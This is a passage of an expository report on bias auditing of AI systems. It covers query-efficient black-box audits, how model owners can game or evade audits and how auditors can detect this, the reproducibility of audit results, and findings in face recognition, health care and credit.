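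Each of these decisions was a single request, and no software ran. A real agent might check one applicant's references but search the web for information about another, so the two cases could not be compared step by step. The tester would need to run each version many times and compare the final decisions, the delays and the demands made of each applicant. Testing the parts separately may not be enough. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit scoring by several agents in which the system as a whole was biased, but the researchers could not trace the bias to any one agent.

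## Auditing a system from outside when its owner may game the audit

An outside auditor with black-box access can measure how a system's answers differ between groups, as long as the system treats the auditor like any other user. The owner (the provider or deployer that controls access) can undermine the audit by limiting the number of queries or tampering with the answers.

Even when the owner is honest, a precise estimate takes many queries. The hiring tool in the running example selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B. An auditor who submits random applications needs about 710 from each group to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,400 from each group.

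### Choosing the most informative queries

Active auditing saves queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. BAFA, the method that Hartmann and colleagues propose, estimates how much a system's ability to rank cases correctly, measured by the AUC, differs between two groups. In hate speech detection, for instance, the AUC for a group is the chance that a hateful comment about that group gets a higher score than a harmless one about the same group.

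1. The auditor gathers a pool of texts with known groups and known correct answers, and sends the system a small sample.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to imitate the scores received so far. One also makes the gap between the groups as large as those scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow. The true gap should lie between the two.
3. The auditor sends the texts on which the two models disagree most, because those answers should narrow the range fastest.
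4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the range is narrow enough, then reports its midpoint.

Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with random sampling within each group, using pools of about 50,000 texts. One system was a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, tested on comments from news sites (the CivilComments data). The other was GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies (Bias-in-Bios). These are the average numbers of queries needed over 20 runs:

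| System | True gap in AUC | Target error | BAFA | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | about 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier | about 0.14 | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from an artificial case with a large gap. With the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold, and BAFA did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The result in the last row has little practical value because an error of 0.05 is larger than the gap. The method also needs correct labels and repeated training on specialised chips, which small organisations may struggle to afford. The range it gives is also not guaranteed, particularly when the imitating models differ a lot from the audited one.

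In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask the owner for less information. The auditor submits one person from each group, and the owner reveals only the difference between the decisions. With two groups, the answer is 1 if the tool selects only the first person, −1 if only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The auditor starts with all the patterns of differences that the owner's type of model could produce, queries only pairs on which the remaining patterns differ, and discards every pattern that an answer contradicts. A surviving pattern, called a bias probe, gives the overall gap and shows where it is concentrated. In the COMPAS data, for example, racial disparities were larger among people with several earlier arrests.

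Ajarra and Basu tested linear models, random forests and small neural networks on COMPAS, German credit and student performance data. After 1,000 queries, their method's error was generally well below that of random sampling. A rival method that reconstructs the whole model reached almost zero error only when it identified the model exactly. Ajarra and Basu compare accuracy at a given number of queries, so they give no figure for queries saved to compare with BAFA's.

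### How an owner can pass without being fair

BAFA takes the system's answers at face value, but an owner can answer the auditor differently from its customers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show how few answers the owner may need to change. To hide an excessive gap in selection rates, it must alter at least

(true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit.

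If an audit tests 200 people from each group, the system's owner can hide one percentage point of the gap between them by altering two answers. In the running example, five false answers would raise the impact ratio to the four-fifths limit without benefiting any real applicant.

Owners have interfered with outside scrutiny. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public library. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. This made its platform look cleaner without Meta having to check advertisers systematically. Auditors often have to announce an audit in advance, which makes such preparation easier.

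An owner can also choose which records the auditor sees. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* that a selected sample can satisfy a fairness limit that the full data violate, and sometimes still pass statistical tests of whether it is representative. Passing these tests with a selected sample gets harder as the sample grows. They advise auditors not to let the owner pick the sample, to ask for large samples and to combine several tests of representativeness. The tests require access to the full data, or at least to further samples from it.

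### Changing the model after the audit

The owner can also pass honestly and then deploy a different model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company could add in this way. They assume that the auditor checks B people from a fixed dataset, once. The company must keep its decisions about those people but may change all the others, using a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. Even if the auditor chooses the B people as well as possible, the company can widen the gap in selection rates by at least

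(N − B) / s,

where s is the size of the larger group and N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them.

In the running example, N contains 251 people, the 220 rejected in group A and the 31 selected in group B. If the auditor checks 100 of them, the company can still widen the gap by (251 − 100) / 400, or about 38 percentage points, from 14 to 52. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 251, half of all applicants. If the auditor instead checked 100 applicants at random, the company could typically widen the gap by about 69 points, because many of the checks would fall on decisions it has no reason to change.

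A representative sample measures the current gap well, but it leaves more decisions open to later manipulation than a sample aimed at blocking changes. Verma and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that no way of choosing queries beats random sampling against a company with a sufficiently flexible model, so active auditing can't be relied on to save queries in that case.

Ordinary models are less flexible than the theory assumes. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, the company could add much less unfairness than in the worst case. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it could add very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. But as Godinot and colleagues point out, an owner can override selected answers without retraining the model, and using a simple model doesn't protect against that.

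An auditor can still estimate the gap at the time of the audit, if the answers are genuine, and can later check that the decisions about the audited people have not changed. But a single audit can't guarantee the gap will stay small for everyone else. The bounds don't cover repeated audits or monitoring of live decisions, either of which would give a company less freedom to change its model unnoticed.

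### Detecting and preventing manipulation

If an auditor's only evidence is what the owner sends, the auditor can't detect a consistent set of false answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, therefore add a second source that the owner doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. In an experiment on census income data, they linked the sources by guessing people's sex from their names, which was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 of 750 queries cross-checked, an honest owner would produce about 7 mismatches by chance, while an owner who altered 10% of the answers would produce about 19. With this many cross-checks, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time.

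The auditor must estimate the normal mismatch rate from data the owner can't influence. Otherwise, the owner could make false answers look like ordinary errors. A second source is also harder to find for a hiring tool than for a social media platform, because outsiders rarely see the tool's decisions. Auditors might be able to use rejection letters collected from applicants.

Where no second source exists, the auditor can use prior knowledge of what a reasonable model would answer. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor holds a set of cases with known correct outcomes and becomes suspicious if the owner's answers disagree with too many of them. The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because an owner who knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The method also assumes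 that an honest model would mostly agree with the auditor's cases. This is reasonable for loan repayment, but less so for hiring, where people may disagree about who was qualified.

In covert testing, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer, so the owner doesn't know which answers to alter. The auditor needs access to the live system, and the owner may notice unusual traffic. As the hiring studies showed, language models can also detect some paired tests.

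Even a few covert answers can expose an owner who manipulates an official audit. The auditor includes the same cases in the audit and checks whether the answers match. If the owner alters m of n answers, and each of k such cases goes unnoticed with probability q, the chance of catching the owner is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

With 50 cases, a q of 0.8 and two altered answers out of 400, the chance is only 18%.

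Godinot and colleagues make manipulation easier to detect by hiding which answers the auditor will use. The owner first commits to answers for a long list of cases. The auditor then retrieves some of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. To pass reliably, the owner has to falsify answers throughout the list. The researchers calculated that hiding half the racial gap in the COMPAS data would take 156 altered answers instead of 39. With 50 covertly checked cases, the chance of detection would rise from 68% to 90%.

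The retrieval takes seconds, even from large databases. However, the owner has to cooperate, and the list has to represent the people the system actually judges. The method is also weak when one group is small or the gap is slight. In a hate speech dataset where the smaller language group made up 8% of the cases, the chance of detection was below 3% even with 50 checked cases.

Bias probes partly protect against an owner who falsifies only some answers. The auditor sends several similar pairs in place of each planned query and takes the most common answer. With a linear model on the COMPAS data, Ajarra and Basu gave the owner a 40% chance of falsifying each answer, and the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The method needs that chance to stay below one half, but an owner who controls the audit interface has no reason to keep it that low.

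Cryptographic proofs address the risk that the owner shows the auditor one model and gives customers another. The owner publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties the owner to one model without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed model produced a given answer, without revealing the model's weights. If the auditor and the customers both check such proofs against the same commitment, they know they are dealing with the same model. A proof supplied only during the audit would not establish this. Godinot and colleagues note that these methods need the owner's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer.

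The auditor may also be dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an owner who colludes with one of several auditors, and notes that a proof of correct computation doesn't show that an auditor used the model's real answers. Its proposed system compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's own history rather than with other auditors' reports, so an honest auditor with unusual results isn't penalised.

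### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) state their position in the title of their paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum. They say that it works for any type of model, lets the auditor try new inputs and carries fewer risks than stronger access, and that its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. But this guarantee holds only if the auditor reaches the live system, and an owner can prevent that by providing a separate audit interface.

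An auditor with white-box access to the model's weights can run it independently, so the owner can't see the queries or alter the answers. But the owner could still hand over a different model from the one it uses. For a bias audit, reliable records of live decisions may therefore be more useful than the weights. The weights become more useful when the auditor wants to know why a disparity between groups exists or to search for rare failures.

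Owners have legitimate reasons to limit access. Weights and code can be trade secrets, and records of decisions contain personal data. EU law also restricts sharing sensitive data for bias checks. These concerns are a reason to bind auditors to secrecy or have them work on the owner's premises, but they don't justify leaving the owner in sole control of the evidence.

Black-box access is itself risky because someone with enough answers can train a copy of the model. An audit that reconstructs the model produces such a copy. Bias probes that compare how the tool treats two people reveal less, since an answer of 0 doesn't show whether it selected both or rejected both. Ajarra and Basu measure the leak by how far the answers narrow down the possible models. Going from 1,000 candidates to 20 reveals log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. In their experiments, bias probes leaked substantially less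 than reconstruction did. They also proved that finding a small set of bias probes that would identify every candidate model is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. A particular model could still be easy to copy.

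## Whether a repeated bias audit gives the same answer

Even without sampling error, two auditors who test the same hiring tool on the same applicants can report different impact ratios. The vendor may have retrained the model between the two audits, or the second auditor's computer may round numbers differently. If the tool uses a hosted language model, the provider may have changed that model. The auditors may also have grouped or filtered the records differently.

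In the running example, changing five of the 500 decisions, or 1%, can turn a failure into a pass. If all five are rejections in group B that become selections, the impact ratio rises from 0.69 to 0.80, the four-fifths limit.

### Retraining

Developers usually pick training records at random, and many models start from random values. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity.

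The tool in the example makes 73 mistakes, rejecting 46 qualified applicants and selecting 27 unqualified ones. A retrained version that made its mistakes on 73 other applicants would treat 146 of the 500 applicants differently. The audit's verdict could change too. Suppose the new version selected 179 people from group A, 161 of them qualified, and 36 from group B, 25 of them qualified. It would still make 73 mistakes, but its impact ratio would be 0.80.

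Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often retraining changes the decision about a person. They trained 100 simple models on the COMPAS data about American defendants, each on a different random sample from the same training records. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another, so the prediction for that person depended on which model a developer kept.

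Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, it is

1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1)).

With 100 models, a 90-10 split gives 0.82 and an even split gives about 0.5. When Cooper and colleagues used random forests, a more flexible type of model, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7 and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5.

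Retraining also changed the gaps between groups. One random forest wrongly flagged 20% of non-white defendants and 10% of white defendants as future reoffenders. Another wrongly flagged 17% of non-white defendants and 21% of white defendants. An auditor who saw only one model could have reported bias against either group. The average rates across 100,100 simpler models were 14.8% for non-white defendants and 12.5% for white defendants. The team found similarly small gaps in error rates in almost all the credit, census and mortgage data they tried, before applying any method to reduce bias. They concluded that most standard benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for arbitrary predictions, and that earlier findings of bias from a handful of models are unreliable.

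The second conclusion is better supported than the first. In the paper's tables, each group's two error figures add up to its total error rate, so they are shares of everyone in the group. Equalised odds uses different denominators, and false positives are measured as a share of the people who did not reoffend. If the reoffending rates were 51% and 39%, as Chouldechova reported for Black and white defendants, the averages above would correspond to false-positive rates of about 30% and 20%. This conversion is rough because the non-white group includes more than Black defendants, but a 10-point gap is hard to call close to fair.

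Equal error rates also don't imply equal selection rates. In the Texas mortgage data, simple models approved an average of 64.7% of Hispanic applicants and 78.0% of others, and accounting for arbitrariness barely changed this gap. Averaging across models is the right way to judge a training method, but a lender normally uses one model, so an audit of a deployed tool has to test the version in use.

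An auditor who wants to know whether one training method is fairer than another needs several retrained copies of each. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of language models adapted to speech, gives a rule for comparing single copies. If σ is the standard deviation of a fairness measure across retrained copies, two single copies must differ by more than

1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ

before the difference exceeds what the seed alone would usually produce. If σ were 0.04 for the hiring tool's impact ratio, the limit would be 0.11, which is the whole distance from 0.69 to 0.80. The study estimated σ from only six runs, and the number of copies needed varied enormously. For one measure of accent bias, detecting a modest difference would take 94 copies, "more than anyone will train".

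Some reported reductions in bias may be due to chance. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites a re-examination of bias reduction methods for clinical texts, which found no statistically significant improvement after accounting for randomness in training.

### Arithmetic

Even an unchanged model can make different decisions on different computers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and chips and software differ in how they round numbers and the order in which they add them. If the decision threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.50001 on one machine may be 0.49999 on another, which changes the decision.

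Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the trained model, records, threshold and audit code fixed and varied how the computer carried out the calculation. They used public data on income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. The models were three conventional types and two open-weight language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. One set of tests changed only the arithmetic, for example by using TF32, a faster mode on NVIDIA chips that rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them. The other set used 16-bit and 8-bit configurations, which are cheaper to run and common in deployment. These configurations can also round the model's weights or use different software.

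These are the numbers of decisions that changed in the language models, compared with a high-precision calculation:

| Configuration | Smaller model (204,204 decisions) | Larger model (89,133 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit | 0 | baseline |
| TF32 | 41 | 23 |
| 16-bit | 586 | 580 |
| 8-bit | 3,654 | 3,059 |

Which people were affected also depended on the chip. TF32 changed 41 of the smaller model's decisions on one NVIDIA chip and 39 on another, but only about 22 decisions changed on both.

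Group statistics changed more often than verdicts. Changing only the arithmetic shifted 15 of 120 gaps and impact ratios by more than 0.001, and the cheaper configurations shifted 108 of 120. In the planned tests, changing only the arithmetic affected none of 312 verdicts, including significance tests and model rankings as well as passes and failures. The cheaper configurations changed 29 verdicts, about half of them rankings. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule.

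Zhang and Chu stress that they did not find that ordinary changes in precision routinely reverse an audit's conclusions. At the thresholds they had fixed in advance, verdicts changed only where the confidence interval already included the limit, so those verdicts were uncertain to begin with. Retraining with a new seed had a larger effect, changing 6 of 60 verdicts for one small neural network.

The hiring example supports the same conclusion. Among 500 applicants, about 0.1 decisions would change at the smaller model's TF32 rate and about 9 at its 8-bit rate. Perhaps two of those 9 would be in group B, too few to raise the ratio from 0.69 to 0.80. But if the tool had selected 35 people from group B instead of 31, one changed decision would be enough to reach 0.80.

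Changes also don't always cancel out. One setting on an Apple chip cuts off digits instead of rounding, which pushed scores near the threshold in one direction. All 31 changed decisions in the employment data went the same way, and 27 concerned men, although men made up only 38 of the 71 people whose scores lay in the affected range.

In the most striking case, the larger model predicted who was employed, and the tolerance was a gap of 5 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates. The standard version failed with a gap of 5.67 points, and the 8-bit version passed with a gap of 4.17 points. However, the 8-bit version also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made it select as many people as the standard version, the gap was 5.41 points and it failed. The 8-bit version had passed because it selected more people, so its pass is weak evidence that it was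 fairer.

A company could exploit such differences by choosing a configuration that passes. Zhang and Chu therefore propose that the auditor list the acceptable configurations before scoring, run each one at least twice and report the full range of results. The extra work is practical for small models, but the standard 32-bit calculation took about four times as long as TF32 on the same chip for the smaller language model and six times as long for the larger one.

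### Silent updates to hosted models

With a hosted language model, the auditor controls neither the training nor the arithmetic. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. Models from several providers read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled gender and origin. The main comparison was between elite universities such as Harvard and less prestigious ones such as the University of Utah. University prestige is not a protected attribute, but its effect was large enough to track over time.

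Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same route. Given the same prompts, it offered founders from elite universities about €13,000 more than other founders, down from €17,000. Nine effects of name and university had changed significantly when tested together (p = 0.005), but no single effect had changed significantly under the strictest test, which treated the 36 founder names as the sample. A repeat five weeks later gave almost the same premium for elite universities, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

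The bias took a different form in replacement models. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders, and its 2026 successor gave them only €9,000 more. But the gap between the shares of elite-university and other founders who were funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the comparison of amounts would have reported a large improvement.

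Facchini concludes that bias can persist across a whole class of models while the evidence about any one model goes out of date. All 16 runs, covering models from five providers, favoured founders from elite universities, but the size of the advantage varied widely. The evidence for silent changes to a model is weaker than the evidence for replacement of one model by another. The 2025 responses didn't record which model had answered, so Facchini can say that the results under the name GPT-4.1 changed, but not why. Anthropic's Claude also gave these founders a significantly larger advantage after only five weeks, but one repeat per model isn't enough to distinguish a lasting change from an unusual run.

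The providers' own documents show that they can change what runs under a model's name, which makes expiry hard to notice. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and announced this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. OpenAI states that changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter the output of the same model. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI's policy promised six months' notice for models such as GPT-4.1, but the company gave three. New York City accepts a bias audit for a year, so an employer could comply with the city's rule using an audit of a model that no longer exists.

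Facchini uses the term evidence anchoring for tying an audit result to the system it describes. The auditor should request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and log the model name requested, the name returned with each response and any fingerprint the server supplies. The auditor should also keep the exact prompt and the rules for the answer, so that a later tester can rule out changes in the test itself. A retirement notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint should trigger another audit, however recent the last one was. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of this problem because it decides when the model changes.

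### Analysts' choices

Auditors given the same model decisions must still choose how to analyse them. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) tested how much those choices matter, using models that predicted public health insurance coverage from US census data. It measured racial bias as the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap). It combined two ways of grouping races, two rules on excluding small groups and seven choices of population, such as everyone, citizens only or residents of San Francisco. This gave 28 ways to evaluate each model without changing its predictions.

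For 94.5% of the 61,440 models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One model whose scores varied by a typical amount had a gap of 0.64 under the default method and zero under at least one other. A company could search for such a method to present a discriminatory model as fair, which Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking.

Careful auditors would probably disagree much less. The default method reports the largest gap between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. The true-positive rate of a group with two or three qualifying members can easily be 0% or 100%. Merging all minorities into one group removes that noise but can hide real discrimination against one of them. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding small groups. They generated the 28 methods by computer, so the spread shows how far auditors could disagree.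 Measuring actual disagreement would require a study of real audit teams.

More ordinary choices can also change a verdict. Some records in Zhang and Chu's census data represent more people than others, and weighting them accordingly changed 4 of 96 verdicts. In the mortgage data, three verdicts changed between configurations only because the analysis treated applications by couples of different sexes or ethnicities as a separate "joint" group. The choice of software also matters because some fairness packages let the user pick the comparison group. Picking group B would change the hiring tool's ratio from 0.69 to 1.45.

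Fixing the analysis in advance prevents an auditor from picking a favourable result, but the chosen analysis may still be unusual. Simson and colleagues recommend also running the other plausible analyses and showing the whole spread of results. For the hiring tool, an auditor might report the ratio with and without incomplete applications, so that readers know if only one version passes.

### What the report must record

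The list below combines the recommendations of Zhang and Chu and of Facchini with what the studies of retraining and analysts' choices imply.

| What could differ | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Model | Version, a digital fingerprint of the weights, training data, how the developer split it, random seeds |
| Arithmetic | Chip, software versions, number formats, how the system batches requests, what happens to a score exactly at the threshold |
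| Hosted service | Date of each request, model name requested and returned, server fingerprint, full prompt, settings |
| Analysis | Records used and excluded, groups, comparison group, weights, measure, tolerance, code |
| Results | Every score and decision, with the results of each repeated run |

The last row matters most for a hosted model, because nobody can rerun the test once the provider retires the model. Another tester can still recalculate the gaps from the stored decisions and try other groupings. That checks the analysis, but not whether the model would have given the same answers on another day.

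Few auditors could complete the whole table today. They generally can't verify which chips or number formats a hosted service uses. Zhang and Chu admit that their records fall short of their own standard because they did not log the version of one software library. New York City's published summaries contain selection rates and impact ratios but omit numerical precision.

Keeping a full record can also conflict with privacy law. The EU makes an exception that lets organisations use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to check for bias, but they must eventually delete it. After that, a second tester can check the code and the published totals, but can't recalculate the gaps between ethnic groups from the original records.

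## What bias audits have found in face recognition, health care, credit, welfare and job advertising

A second auditor can repeat a bias audit much more easily in some domains than in others. Face recognition is the easiest, because a tester who took the photographs knows for certain who is in them. Credit and welfare are harder, because people can dispute the record of who deserved a loan or an investigation, and the auditor often can't see that record.

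### Face recognition

A face recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are, and the pair counts as a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Since 2019, NIST has measured how these algorithms' errors differ between groups. Its 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people and, according to the trade site ID Tech, covered 189 algorithms from 99 vendors.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes the current method for one-to-one comparisons. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It then calculates the false match rate for each of 50 combinations of sex (two), age band (five) and region of birth (five), and divides the highest rate by the lowest. Each comparison pairs two people of the same sex, age band and region.

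False matches occur even with flawless photographs, for example when the algorithm was trained on too few faces from one group. Missed matches depend more on how the photograph was taken, such as whether dark skin was well lit. Differences between groups persisted in NIST's September 2026 results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

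Police usually search for one face among many. British forces compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm they used. The laboratory added photographs of 401 volunteers to about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers in this database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not in it.

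With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database. These are the results with a threshold:

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
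| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The person harmed by a false match is someone in the database who resembles the suspect and usually belongs to the same group. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate for Black volunteers was about 140 times the rate for white volunteers. That ratio is very imprecise because the white rate's standard error is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that a single volunteer accounted for all the white false matches. The difference between the two rates is still statistically significant (p < 0.001). Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches, but the algorithm then found only 87% of the Black volunteers it should have found, compared with 98% of the Asian volunteers.

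The police were slow to act on the findings. When the Home Office admitted the bias in December 2025, it had been known for over a year, according to documents seen by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. Police forces had complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had not been told about the bias, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version and that later upgrades had significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using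 outdated Cognitec software*.

The National Physical Laboratory reused the photographs to run the same test on an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office had chosen for its new face-matching service. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, across a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every volunteer and produced no false matches for any group. This is a clear improvement on Cognitec's result, but it also means that the test is now too easy to reveal any remaining differences between groups.

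The photographs are easy ones, because every face was large and sharp and the photographers retook custody and smartphone pictures that were out of focus. Real searches often start with images from security cameras or social media. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that police inspectors found in November 2026 that officers had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. Some investigators also didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, a problem that testing the algorithm alone would not find.

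The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one, which holds more than 19 million photographs. Every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's algorithm had an overall false match rate of 0.2%. If those chances are independent, that rate would rise to about 19% in the full database.

Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, is harder to test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same volunteers walking past police cameras in London. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, it found the system equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50, where false alert rates differed significantly between groups and exceeded 1 in 1,000 for the worst-affected group. The 1 in 1,000 limit comes from police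 guidance, so that criterion at least was set outside the test. The pass at 55 is weaker evidence, because only three volunteers triggered a false alert at that threshold, even with a watchlist ten times as long, and a significance test can hardly detect a disparity from three cases.

University of Cambridge researchers tested the same technology in Essex, with 188 actors walking past police vans. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras identified about half of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. In both tests, correct identification rates were highest among Black people or Black men, but only the Cambridge difference was statistically significant. Four of the six people the cameras misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the actors. Chance alone would produce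 four or more out of six about 4% of the time. Essex police paused the cameras, revised their procedures and then said they were confident enough to resume.

Records of live use can't replace such tests. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police cameras were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. But nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras missed, or whether they missed some groups more often.

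### Health care

Health data are rarely as certain as a known identity, but hospitals may hold several measures of the same patient's health. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) relied on such measures to study a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The tool scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, and at the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme.

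The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with the costs and illnesses in their records. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those put forward for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

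The developer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its own national data and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the developer and the researchers changed the tool to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Companies have rarely both confirmed an audit's main finding and largely corrected the problem.

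Diagnoses measure need better than cost does, but both can understate it, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor will have fewer recorded illnesses as well as lower bills. If Black patients' illnesses were under-recorded, the true disparity was larger than the audit found.

More recent audits have tested whether results carry over from one hospital to another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, corrected medical imaging models so that their errors were similar across groups. The correction worked on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest on images from elsewhere. Hospitals differ in patients, equipment and ways of recording a diagnosis, so a correction fitted to one may not work at another.

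Findings of bias have sometimes applied to new settings more reliably than findings of fairness. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested models that look for disease in chest X-rays, using five datasets from around the world. Compared with radiologists, the models consistently missed more disease in marginalised groups, especially in Black women. A hospital that buys such a model therefore has good reason to suspect bias before testing it, but it can't rely on another hospital's finding that the model is fair.

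A paired test keeps the clinical details the same, so auditors don't need to know who was really ill. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They also recommended mental health assessments far more often for some groups, including gay and transgender patients, than the clinical details warranted. Other researchers can repeat this test without access to a hospital, but it measures the models' advice, not what happens to patients.

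### Credit

Obermeyer and colleagues had data on every patient's race and later illnesses, regardless of what the tool had decided, but auditors of American consumer loans usually don't know the applicants' race or whether the people the lender rejected would have repaid.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, audited Upstart, an online lender whose model used information about applicants' education. It requested quotes for a $30,000 loan for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. The group's report, *Educational Redlining* (2020), found that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. This is strong evidence that the university affected the price for that applicant profile, but it doesn't show how Black applicants as a whole fared.

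Upstart then agreed to let an outside law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model. The firm had to infer applicants' race from their names and addresses, which introduces errors. It found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants, and looked for a less discriminatory alternative.

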